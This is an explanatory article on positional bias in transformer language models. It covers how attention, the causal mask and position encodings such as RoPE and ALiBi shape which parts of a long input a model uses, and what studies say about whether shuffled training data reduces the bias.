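# Positional bias in transformer language models and whether training on shuffled data corrects it

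## How transformers represent position, and what positional bias is

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and people now give them long inputs such as contracts or folders of code. Positional bias is a change in a model's accuracy caused only by where information appears in the input. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. The model read twenty documents, one of which held the answer to a question. Accuracy was 62.8% when that document came first, 51.3% when it came fifteenth, and 63.5% when it came last, although the question and the documents stayed the same.

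Researchers call this U-shaped curve "lost in the middle". Primacy bias is better use of the beginning of an input, and recency bias is better use of its end. Whether training on reordered inputs can reduce these biases depends on what causes them, and several proposed causes lie in how transformers handle order.

### Attention and the causal mask

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with stacks of six layers, and large language models now have dozens.

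Attention is the step in each layer where information passes from one token to another. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector for that token. The attention score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length d:

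score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function turns token i's scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A score two points higher gives a weight about seven times as large. The token's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer adds this output to the vector the token already had (the residual connection), then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately.

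A layer does this computation several times in parallel, with different matrices each time, and each run is called a head. One head can put most of its weight on the previous word while another attends to a matching name a thousand tokens back.

A model that learns by predicting the next token must not have access to that token in advance. The causal mask prevents this by letting each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In practice, the layer sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. As a result, when the question comes after the documents, the documents' tokens cannot draw on the question, though its tokens can draw on them.

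### Why order needs an encoding

Suppose an attention layer with no mask and no position information processes the three tokens *dog bites man*. The query for *bites* has a score of 2 with the key for *dog*, 0 with the key for *bites* and 1 with the key for *man*. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for *bites* is then 0.67 times the value vector for *dog*, plus 0.09 times the one for *bites*, plus 0.24 times the one for *man*.

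Reordering the tokens to *man bites dog* leaves the layer with the same three vectors, so it computes the same three scores and sums the same terms in a different order. *Bites* therefore gets exactly the same vector in both sentences, as do *dog* and *man*, and no later layer can recover who bit whom. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives the general rule that reordering the input to such a layer reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

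The causal mask breaks this symmetry. Under the mask, *bites* averages over only itself and the word before it, which is *dog* in one sentence and *man* in the other. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) tested causal models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Without a position encoding, they reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, of 13.10, against 13.05 with a learned encoding. A model without a causal mask, which learns by filling in blanks, had a perplexity of 147 without an encoding and about 4 with one. Haviv et al. conjecture that causal attention lets a model effectively count how many tokens precede each one.

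### The main position encodings

A position encoding tells a transformer's attention layers where each token is in the sequence. The simplest kind is learned absolute positions. The model keeps a table with one trained vector per position and adds each vector to the embedding of the token at that position. GPT-2 and GPT-3 work this way. The table has a fixed length, so the model has no vectors for positions beyond it.

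Sinusoidal encoding also adds a vector for each position, but computes it from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. Although the formula gives a vector for any position, models that use it can still predict less accurately on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained a sinusoidal model on 512-token inputs and found that its predictions got worse once inputs exceeded that length by more than about 50 tokens.

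Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position and adds nothing to the token vectors. In the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their rotations remains, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

ALiBi, which Press and his co-authors introduced, leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty from each attention score, equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. At a slope of 1/2, a token 20 places back loses 10 points, which shrinks its weight relative to the current token about 22,000-fold. At 1/256, it loses only about 0.08 points. Press and colleagues say the method has a built-in bias towards recent text.

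The last option is no explicit encoding, as in the models that Haviv and colleagues trained, where order enters through the mask alone.

RoPE is the standard position encoding. Li's survey of published designs up to August 2026 finds that open language models have mostly used it since 2022, with exceptions such as BLOOM and Falcon, which use ALiBi. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a trend from using RoPE in every layer towards hybrids. SmolLM3, for instance, uses RoPE in three layers out of every four and no encoding in the fourth. Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token window, has no explicit position encoding and gets order from recurrent layers, which read tokens in sequence. The encoding used in many closed commercial models is unknown; OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, doesn't specify it.

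### Two kinds of positional bias, and how to measure them

Some questions need one passage from the input, and others need several. To say which of two people is older, for example, a model must find two birth dates, which may be side by side or a hundred pages apart. Tests can therefore vary the position of a single needed passage or the gap, meaning the amount of other text between passages that the model has to combine. A model may handle changes in position well but changes in the gap badly, or the reverse.

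The usual test of positional bias for a single passage uses a question, one document that contains the answer, and a set of distractors, which are documents without the answer. The experimenter moves the answer document through the list and keeps everything else the same. Ma and colleagues use slots 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 of twenty. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five slots and defines an unbiased model as one whose score stays about the same however the documents are ordered.

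LongPiBench, a benchmark that Tian, Li and colleagues introduced in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024), has the clearest design for testing the effect of the gap between relevant pieces of information. Each question requires about ten pieces. In one series, all the pieces sit together in one of sixteen equal segments of the input, and the cluster moves from the first segment to the last. In the other series, the pieces start out adjacent and move apart in sixteen steps until they are spread evenly over the whole input. The first piece is placed at random in this second series, so that a drop in accuracy reflects the spacing and not the location. Tian, Li and colleagues call the location "absolute position" and the spacing "relative position". These terms are unrelated to absolute and relative encodings, so a model with RoPE can show either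 bias.

In both series, the total length has to stay fixed because longer inputs are harder in themselves, and the question has to stay in the same place. In LongPiBench, the two models tested did much worse when the question came only after the text than when it came first, as one might expect from the causal mask.

Three numbers summarise a curve of accuracy over positions. Mean accuracy is the average over the tested positions of the answer document. Worst-position accuracy is the lowest accuracy at any tested position, which is what a user can count on without control over where the document appears. The best-worst difference is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The figures below are invented and show one model before training and after two different treatments.

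| Place of answer document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Mean | Worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 62 | 54 | 60 | 74 | 66 | 54 | 26 |
| After treatment A | 56 | 55 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 2 |
| After treatment B | 70 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 76 | 70 | 66 | 10 |

Treatment A has the smaller gap between its best and worst positions, but it made the model worse because it closed the gap by lowering performance at the ends of the curve. Treatment B leaves performance visibly uneven across positions, but improves both the mean and the worst position. A claim that a method "removes" positional bias should therefore come with its mean and worst-position performance.

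Small effects can come from chance or from the scoring method. With 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about two points, so even an unbiased model can show a difference of a few points between its best and worst positions. Using the same questions in every position reduces this noise. The usual scoring rule accepts any output that contains the right answer, which favours long outputs, and training often changes how long a model's answers are. Ma and colleagues used a second language model as judge for this reason.

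### Three stages of training and three things to shuffle

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network starts from random numbers and learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Continued pretraining trains a finished model further on the same task, often with longer sequences. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples of a particular task, such as answering questions from documents. For example, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Untie the Knots*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2, an open Chinese model family, on 20 billion tokens to extend its sequence length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 2,287 examples in under an hour on one graphics processor.

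"Training on shuffled data" can mean three different operations. One is document shuffling, which is used mostly in fine-tuning. The trainer puts whole documents in random order, including the one containing the answer, and leaves the text inside each document intact. Without shuffling, the documents are often in the order a search engine ranked them, so a document's position is related to its content.

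For chunk shuffling, *Untie the Knots* splits documents at random points, mixes the pieces with pieces of other documents in one long sequence, and marks the cuts with special tokens. To predict how a document continues, the model has to find the earlier part of that document across a stretch of unrelated text. Short documents thus give the model practice at using distant context, so training doesn't require more long documents, which are scarce.

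A position-index shift changes the position numbers assigned to tokens but leaves the text in place. A passage of 2,000 tokens normally has positions 0 to 1,999. *PoSE* (2023), a fine-tuning method for longer inputs, skips numbers at chunk boundaries, so the first half might keep 0 to 999 while the second half gets 7,000 to 7,999. The encoding then treats the halves as 6,000 tokens further apart than they are, with no more computation than a short text needs. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shifts positions without any training. It renumbers them only when the finished model runs, so that distant text is assigned distances that were common in training.

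### The rival explanations

One explanation for positional bias is the position encoding. If attention scores fall with distance, as they do by design in ALiBi and less directly in RoPE, a model will favour text close to where it is used, which produces recency bias. Changing the encoding should then change how accuracy varies with position, even if the training text stays the same.

Another explanation is the causal mask combined with depth. An early token can influence a late token directly or through the tokens between them, and each layer multiplies these routes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a simplified attention network, the influence on every token converges on the first token as layers are added. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that bias towards the start is structurally inevitable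 and present before training begins. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, consider the mask, residual connections and position encoding together, and derive broad, often U-shaped bias profiles from the architecture alone.

Training data may be a third cause of positional bias. An and colleagues counted the distances between pairs of tokens in 2,048-token training sequences and found that less than 5% were 1,536 or more. Ma and colleagues add that fine-tuning examples alone can teach a model to prefer certain positions whenever position carries information about the answer.

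Li and colleagues report that the bias shrinks as models get larger and that thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, show almost none. They therefore doubt that the strongest systems have much bias left to explain.

These views disagree about whether an untrained network already favours certain positions, whether the bias follows the data when the architecture stays the same, and whether the flat curves of large models persist when the evidence lies in several distant places. Experiments can settle these questions, and the answers determine what shuffling could achieve. If the data cause the bias, reordering them removes it. If the mask or the encoding causes it, shuffled training can at most teach the model to compensate, and the compensation may not work on inputs unlike those it trained on.

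## The case that position encodings favour nearby tokens

One explanation for recency bias is that the designers of position encodings built it in. Nearby words tend to bear on each other more than distant ones, so an encoding that raises attention scores between neighbours gives a model a useful starting assumption. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) describes most encodings as fixed schemes that carry this human assumption. These schemes include RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer, whose position vectors become less similar as the distance between tokens grows. Su and colleagues, who proposed RoPE, gave the decline of attention with distance as a reason for its structure, and *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists this decline among RoPE's key properties.

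If position encodings favour nearby tokens, a chatbot that starts its answer at the end of the input gives the last document more weight than the first, even when their content is the same. Similarly, a token on page 90 gives less weight to a birth date on page 1 than to one on page 89. This would explain why models make better use of the end of the input, but their better use of the beginning needs another cause, such as the causal mask.

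### RoPE's score as a sum of waves

RoPE splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers, so a head whose vectors have 128 entries has 64 pairs. Each pair is an arrow on a flat plane, with a length and a direction. For a token at position p, RoPE turns arrow n by the angle p·ωₙ, where ωₙ is the pair's frequency in radians per token (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). All the frequencies come from one number, the base B. In a head with h pairs, numbered from zero:

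ωₙ = B^(−n/h)

The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before by a constant factor. Su and colleagues set the base at 10,000, while Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, uses 500,000.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, derive the score with complex numbers. Write the query's pair as Qₙ = q₁ + i·q₂ and the key's pair as Kₙ = k₁ + i·k₂. Turning an arrow by an angle φ then means multiplying it by e^(iφ). The dot product of two arrows is the real part of one multiplied by the conjugate of the other, which is the same number with the sign of its imaginary part flipped. With the query at position a and the key at position b, pair n therefore contributes

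Re[ Qₙ·e^(i·a·ωₙ) · conj(Kₙ)·e^(−i·b·ωₙ) ] = Re[ Qₙ·conj(Kₙ)·e^(i·m·ωₙ) ], where m = a − b

The two positions have merged into the distance m. Adding up the pairs, and putting the usual division by √d into zₙ = Qₙ·conj(Kₙ)/√d, gives the whole score:

S(m) = Re Σ zₙ·e^(i·m·ωₙ) = Σ |zₙ|·cos(m·ωₙ + φₙ)

The score is a sum of cosine waves. The content of the two tokens determines the size |zₙ| and starting angle φₙ of each wave, and the rest depends only on the distance between the tokens. Some waves repeat every few tokens, and others only after tens of thousands.

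Four pairs are enough to show how the sum behaves. With a base of 10,000, their frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Suppose the query and key match perfectly, so that every starting angle is zero, and let every zₙ equal 1. The table gives each pair's contribution at several distances (some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding).

| Distance in tokens | ω = 1 | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.001 | Score |
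|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.78 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 63 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.86 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.13 |

The score does fall on average, from a mean of about 2.9 over distances 0 to 9 to 1.2 over distances 100 to 199 and −0.5 over distances 900 to 999. But it fluctuates widely. At six tokens the fastest pair has almost completed a full turn, and the score is nearly back to its starting value. At 63 tokens two pairs are nearly back in step, and the score is higher than the 3.54 at one token. At 6,283 tokens all four pairs are nearly back in step, and the score is 3.98. They realign this closely because the toy example uses exact factors of ten; a real head, with 64 or 128 pairs, doesn't realign so soon.

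The swings carry over into the attention weights. Suppose the head divides its attention between two copies of the matching key, one 3 tokens back and one 6 tokens back. Raising e to their scores, 1.96 and 3.78, gives about 7.1 and 44, so the weights are 0.14 and 0.86, and the farther copy gets six times as much attention. If the second copy is instead 1,000 tokens back, with a score of 1.13, the nearer copy gets 0.70 and the farther one 0.30. On the decay view, the second comparison is typical, because a perfectly matched key starts with all its waves at their peak, so moving it away can only lower the score from its starting value. In a head with many pairs, the waves also partly cancel, which leaves a smoother decline.

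### ALiBi's penalty

ALiBi has no waves. With s for a head's slope, its score is:

S(m) = q·k/√d − s·m

ALiBi's slopes stay fixed during training. Even at 1/256, the gentlest slope in an eight-head model, a token 1,000 places back loses 3.9 points from its attention score, which cuts its weight about fifty-fold relative to the current token. At 10,000 places the loss is 39 points, so a relevant passage that far back would need a content score 39 points higher than the local text's to get equal weight. Moving a key farther away never raises its score in ALiBi, though it can in RoPE, as between distances 3 and 6 in the toy head.

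Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, show a drawback of this bias in a very small experiment. They trained a model with one attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of a random sequence. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and test sequences had up to 48. The ALiBi head copied the immediately preceding token with about 97% accuracy at length 48, but its accuracy was only 11 to 13% when the target was two places back, with chance at 5%. Because the tokens are random, their content doesn't help, and ALiBi's penalty only grows with distance, so it always favours the previous token over the one before it. With RoPE, the head's attention peaked on the right token in every run at every length, whether the target was one, two or three places back.

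The RoPE head still got worse on longer sequences. Its accuracy at copying the previous token fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, although its peak stayed in the right place. Singh and colleagues explain the loss by dilution. Softmax weights must sum to one, so if the other tokens each get on average a fraction r of the target's weight, the target's own weight in a sequence of L tokens is

1 / (1 + (L − 1)·r)

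When r is 1%, this gives 0.90 for 12 tokens, 0.68 for 48 and 0.09 for 1,000. Dilution lowers accuracy on long inputs wherever the relevant text is, so a drop in accuracy with length is not evidence that an encoding favours nearby text.

### Whether trained RoPE heads decay with distance

*CoCA* (2023) states the decay argument of Su and colleagues as an inequality, in which the size of the score is at most the product of two factors. The first is the largest difference between neighbouring zₙ. The second adds up partial sums of the rotating terms e^(i·m·ωₙ), which all point the same way at distance zero but spread out in many directions at large distances, and so cancel. This second factor makes the upper bound fall with distance, but the score can still rise and fall below the bound. The first factor depends on the vectors that the head has learned, so a head whose zₙ vary sharply from pair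 to pair has a high bound at every distance.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) make the objection precise in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, where they prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that scores highest at exactly that distance. In the toy head, if the key's four arrows start with the rotation they would pick up over 1,000 tokens, the table shifts by 1,000 places. The score is then 4 at a distance of 1,000 and 1.13 at a distance of 0, so the head prefers text 1,000 tokens away even though the encoding is the same.

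Their second result is that the expected score is zero at every distance when the entries of the query and key are independent random draws from a normal distribution. The score declines with distance if all the entries equal one, which is the case that earlier authors plotted. Rotation moves an aligned query and key apart, but it can just as easily bring a misaligned pair closer together.

Trained vectors are neither identical nor random, so neither case settles how a real head behaves. Together, the two cases show that a matching key's score falls with distance, on average, while an unrelated key's score stays around zero, so the matching key's advantage shrinks. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) defines decay this way, as a declining preference for similar tokens over random ones, and uses the definition to derive a minimum base for each context length. A model with a base below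 the minimum can keep a low perplexity on long inputs while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. On this account, distant evidence is harder to distinguish from unrelated tokens, but irrelevant text gets no advantage from being nearby.

Barbero and colleagues then examined Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 pairs in each head. How much a pair can add to a score depends on the lengths of its two arrows, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the longest arrows. Fast pairs mattered mostly in a few specialised heads in the first and last layers. One head in the first layer attends only to the current token and another only to the previous one, whatever the words are. Another head in the model attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Results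 for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

Other models use their frequencies in a similar way. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found a band of pairs with unusually long arrows in several models. Switching off the rotation of the pairs below that band had little effect on performance. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, found that the strongly rotated dimensions in three models did not help the models answer questions about long texts.

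Slow pairs change little within a normal input. A matched pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token loses 0.5% of its contribution after 1,000 tokens and 46% after 10,000. At 1/500,000 of a radian per token, it loses 0.02% after 10,000 tokens. Heads that match content through slow pairs therefore favour nearby text only slightly, and raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 weakens this preference further. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis of a simplified network. Heads that use only slow pairs show a much weaker decay with distance than an explicit distance penalty produces, and the causal mask counteracts the decay over many layers.

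A strong local preference in a RoPE model must therefore come largely from what its heads have learned, such as the previous-token heads in Gemma. ALiBi's slopes are fixed, so an ALiBi model can offset its distance penalty only by raising the content scores of distant text. In a RoPE model, the weights that make attention peak at one distance are trained, so training on other data, such as shuffled text, could move the peak. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* traces the frequencies a model relies on to the distances between words that depend on each other in its training text.

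In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) found that raw attention scores fell over the nearest tokens and rose again towards the beginning of the input, in a U shape. This happened with all three encodings they tested: learned absolute positions, RoPE, and KERPLE, which adds a learnable bias to each score. They left out ALiBi because its fixed bias forces attention to decline over the whole input. They trained small Llama-style models of 125 million parameters on 512-token inputs. To separate position from content, they filled each test input after the opening marker with one random token, repeated, and averaged the scores over all heads and layers.

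In the RoPE model, the pairs behind this pattern had frequencies between π/L and 2π/L, where L is the training length of 512 tokens, so they make between half a turn and a full turn over that length. A matched pair that makes exactly one turn starts at its peak, reaches its lowest point 256 tokens back and peaks again 512 tokens back, so it favours both the nearest and the farthest text. The influence of these pairs shrank during training, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model counteracting an early shortcut.

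RoPE alone could produce a U-shaped preference in this way, but the evidence is limited. Repeating one token makes every query and key match in content, which makes the waves easiest to see, and averaging over heads mixes the specialised ones with the rest. The models were tiny, their inputs were 512 tokens long, and the experiments measured attention scores, not answers. All three models also had a causal mask, which could have caused some of the rise at the beginning.

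Some researchers see decay as worth keeping. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues treat its breakdown on inputs longer than the training length as a fault that limits how well models handle long text. Their experiments suggest that the fault comes from a high proportion of obtuse angles between query and key vectors. This agrees with the mechanism Barbero and colleagues describe, since a pair of vectors that starts at an obtuse angle can gain score as it rotates.

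### Why long inputs confuse a RoPE head

If RoPE only weakly favours nearby text, distance must cause problems in another way. Wu, Du and Peng define two failures, and both come from the formula for S(m).

They call the first semantic reversal. It happens when a relevant key scores higher than another key at distance zero but lower when both are at some larger distance from the query. In their example, the query *country* gives *France* a higher score than *chair* at distance zero and a lower score at some larger distance. In the toy head, suppose key A matches the query only through the fastest pair, with z = 2, and key B only through the slowest, with z = 1. Their scores at distance m are 2·cos(m) and cos(0.001·m). At distance zero A scores 2 and B scores 1, but at distance 3 A scores −1.98 and B still scores 1.00. Over the first few hundred tokens, A scores higher only when cos(m) is above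 about one half, so the order is reversed at about two-thirds of distances.

The second failure is positional insensitivity, which happens when moving a key by one token changes its score too little to matter. Wu, Du and Peng measure the change relative to the overall size of the pair contributions:

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / √(Σ|zₙ|²)

Key B's value of g is never above 0.001. A head that relies on such keys cannot tell a word from its neighbour, which is a problem when it must find the item right after a given one. A head can tell neighbours apart using key A, whose score changes by up to 0.96 of its size at every step. Fast pairs are therefore the ones that distinguish neighbours, but they also cause the reversals, which slow pairs avoid.

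Longer inputs make this conflict worse. A pair counts as fast when it turns many times within the input, so that its contribution over all distances behaves like noise with an average near zero. With Llama 3's base and 64 pairs per head, the fastest pair makes 5,215 turns in 32,768 tokens and the slowest about a hundredth of one. By the frequency formula, 29 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn in 2,048 tokens, 42 in 32,768 and 49 in 131,072. As the input grows, pairs that gave a steady signal start to behave like noise. The pairs that remain steady move so slowly that they add almost nothing to the difference between neighbouring positions. The head must then get that difference from the fast group, which reverses the order of two keys more often as its share of the score grows.

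Wu, Du and Peng turn this into a limit on context length. For a chosen maximum number of reversals and minimum change between neighbours, their theorem gives a length beyond which no single comparison between two keys can meet both requirements. The theorem covers one head in one layer, with the query and keys held fixed, and assumes that the noise is close enough to a normal distribution at the lengths considered. It only rules lengths out, so inputs shorter than the limit may still fail. The limit for one head is not a limit for a full model, which has hundreds of heads that can specialise in matching or in position, as the heads in Gemma do. However, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, report experiments in which several heads and layers were not enough to overcome the problem.

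Du and colleagues also prove the result that bears most directly on the nearby-text view, that as the context grows, the chance that RoPE ranks a much farther position above a nearer one approaches one half. Wu, Du and Peng restate it by drawing one distance at random from M + 1 to 2M and another from 2M + 1 to 3M, for the same key. Once every pair of dimensions has rotated many times within each range, the scores in the two ranges follow the same distribution, so either score is equally likely to be larger. In that limit, a RoPE head has no preference for nearby tokens. Current models have not reached it. With Llama 3's base, the slowest of 64 pairs needs about 2.6 million tokens for one full rotation, so it still gives a slight advantage to nearer matching keys in any input people now use.

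To see which failure matters in practice, Wu, Du and Peng took queries and keys from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the models worked on 49 long-context task settings, and computed how the scores would change at other distances. Tasks that require reasoning over the text were relatively more prone to reversals, and tasks that require retrieving several items were more prone to insensitivity. The rankings of the settings were similar for the two models, with a correlation of 0.66. The method ranks tasks against each other, so it can't measure what share of wrong answers either failure causes. Weakening or strengthening the fast pairs raised accuracy in most settings, which is some evidence that the score-level failures affect the answers.

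### RoPE against no encoding at all

If RoPE's local preference does harm, a model with no position encoding should do better when the needed information is far away. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string belongs to a language, using strings of at most 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They measured the longest length up to which a model makes no mistakes, averaged over five random seeds and three learning rates. They tried RoPE with seven bases, rotating every pair in each case.

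Three of the languages differ in whether a model needs local or distant information to recognise them. For strings that end with *a*, a model needs only the last symbol, and RoPE did better than no encoding at six of the seven bases. The exception was the standard base of 10,000, where the models were perfect only up to a mean length of 45.5. On the other two languages, where distant content matters, RoPE did worse than no encoding at every base. For strings that start with *a*, the needed symbol gets farther from the end as the string gets longer. Models without an encoding were perfect up to a mean length of 470.5, and RoPE models up to between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base. For strings that contain *ab* anywhere, a model has to notice two adjacent symbols and then retrieve that fact from any distance. Models without an encoding reached 92.9, and RoPE models between 46.1 and 61.9.

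Jerad and colleagues explain the pattern through heads that pick out a fixed offset, like the previous-token head in Gemma. Such a head can score each token as C·cos(g·n), where n is the token's distance from the target, g is a frequency and C is a constant. The target scores C and every other token scores less. The head attends only to the target as long as the target's lead is large enough for the softmax to round all other weights to zero. For g = 1, the lead over every token within 5 places is at least 0.46·C. At 6 places it drops to 0.04·C, because 6 radians is nearly a full turn. At 44 places, almost exactly seven turns, it is 0.00016·C, and at 710 places, almost exactly 113 turns, it is about two billionths of C. A head that uses several frequencies is reliable over a longer range, but that range can still end at any given arithmetic precision. RoPE therefore gives a model dependable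 access to nearby tokens up to some length, which Jerad and colleagues describe as a bounded bias towards local text.

A model without an encoding has no such tool, but its score for a symbol it has learned to recognise is the same whether the symbol is 50 or 500 places back. Jerad and colleagues suggest that leaving some pairs unrotated, or some layers without an encoding, could combine the two advantages.

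The experiment is the cleanest evidence that RoPE itself can make distant content harder to use, because the models were otherwise identical. But the setting differs greatly from that of a chatbot reading twenty documents, since the models were small classifiers tested only on strings longer than any in training. The results therefore show how RoPE carries over to unfamiliar distances, not whether a model trained on long inputs would learn to compensate.

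## The case that the causal mask and depth favour the beginning

The causal mask could explain why models also use the beginning of an input well. It gives early tokens more routes to the output than late ones, and every added layer multiplies those routes. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about paths in a graph.

### Counting paths

Attention can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from one token to another whenever the second can attend to the first. Under a causal mask, each token has an arrow to itself and to every later token. Information follows one arrow per layer, so it can stay at a token or move to a later one, but never to an earlier one.

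In a network with four tokens and two layers, the model predicts the next token from the vector of token 4, so only paths that end there matter. Token 1 has four such paths: 1→1→4, 1→2→4, 1→3→4 and 1→4→4. Token 2 has three, token 3 has two, and token 4 has only 4→4→4. With one layer, every token has one path, and with three layers the counts are 10, 6, 3 and 1. In general, a token x places before the last has C(L − 1 + x, x) paths through L layers, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

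The weight of a path is the product of the attention weights along it. If every token divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it, the path 1→1→4 has a weight of 1 × 1/4, because token 1 can attend only to itself, and the path 1→4→4 has a weight of 1/4 × 1/4. Adding the weights of all the paths from an input token to token 4 gives that input token's share in the final vector of token 4.

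| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

Tracing attention backward through the layers shows why the beginning is favoured. A walk starts at token 4 and, at each layer, steps to one of the tokens that the current token attends to. Each step goes back or stays in place, so a walk that reaches token 1 can't leave.

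This also happens when attention is uneven, as long as the query and key matrices stay bounded, because softmax then gives every permitted token at least some minimum weight ε. Wu and colleagues prove that the share of token j then falls at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)·ε)ᵗ as the number of layers t grows, for every token except the first. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the share still converges on the first token, but more slowly.

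A distance penalty works against this. Because paths never turn back, the steps of every path from a token x places back add up to x. A penalty with slope m therefore shrinks all these paths by the same factor, e^(−m·x), and the token's total influence is proportional to

C(L − 1 + x, x) · e^(−m·x)

up to constant factors. The first term grows with distance and the second shrinks, so influence peaks at a distance of about (L − 1)/(eᵐ − 1). With a slope of 1/2, the peak is about 5 tokens back in a 4-layer network and 48 tokens back in a 32-layer one. With a slope of 1/256 and 32 layers, it is about 7,900 tokens back, so in any shorter input the first token has the most influence. RoPE's weaker decay leads to the same trade-off. These distances are rough, because the constant factors can be large in a deep network and the formula assumes one head per layer, while an ALiBi model mixes heads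 with different slopes.

### What small trained networks do

Wu and colleagues then trained small networks in a controlled experiment. Each input had eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of an item from the same class as the query. Each network had one attention head per layer, no feed-forward steps between the layers and a small classifier at the end.

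In one experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places. The test for bias put the same item in two places, with the correct label after only one of them, and then swapped the places. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions must come from position. Adding layers shifted the networks' bias towards earlier places, whichever position encoding they used. A distance penalty shifted it back towards recent items, and RoPE had a much weaker effect in the same direction.

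In this training set, the position of the answer carries no information, which is what document shuffling is meant to achieve. The bias towards early items still appeared. The networks were tiny and lacked parts that real models have, but the result is direct evidence that balanced data are not always enough.

In another experiment, the query matched either the first or the last item, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with RoPE or sinusoidal encoding learned from this data to favour both ends, and their accuracy was U-shaped across positions. A network with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour only the first item, although the last was equally likely to match. If the mask worked as a hidden position encoding, the network should have been able to learn either preference.

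The U shape did not appear when the training data were balanced, or when they favoured only the first, the middle or the last place. In these experiments, the mask and depth produced a bias towards the beginning, and the U shape appeared only when the data favoured both ends. Wu and colleagues leave open whether natural text also favours both ends, though they note that writers often put important information at the beginning and the end.

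### Attention sinks

Trained models favour the first token. An attention sink is a token that collects a large share of attention whatever its content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

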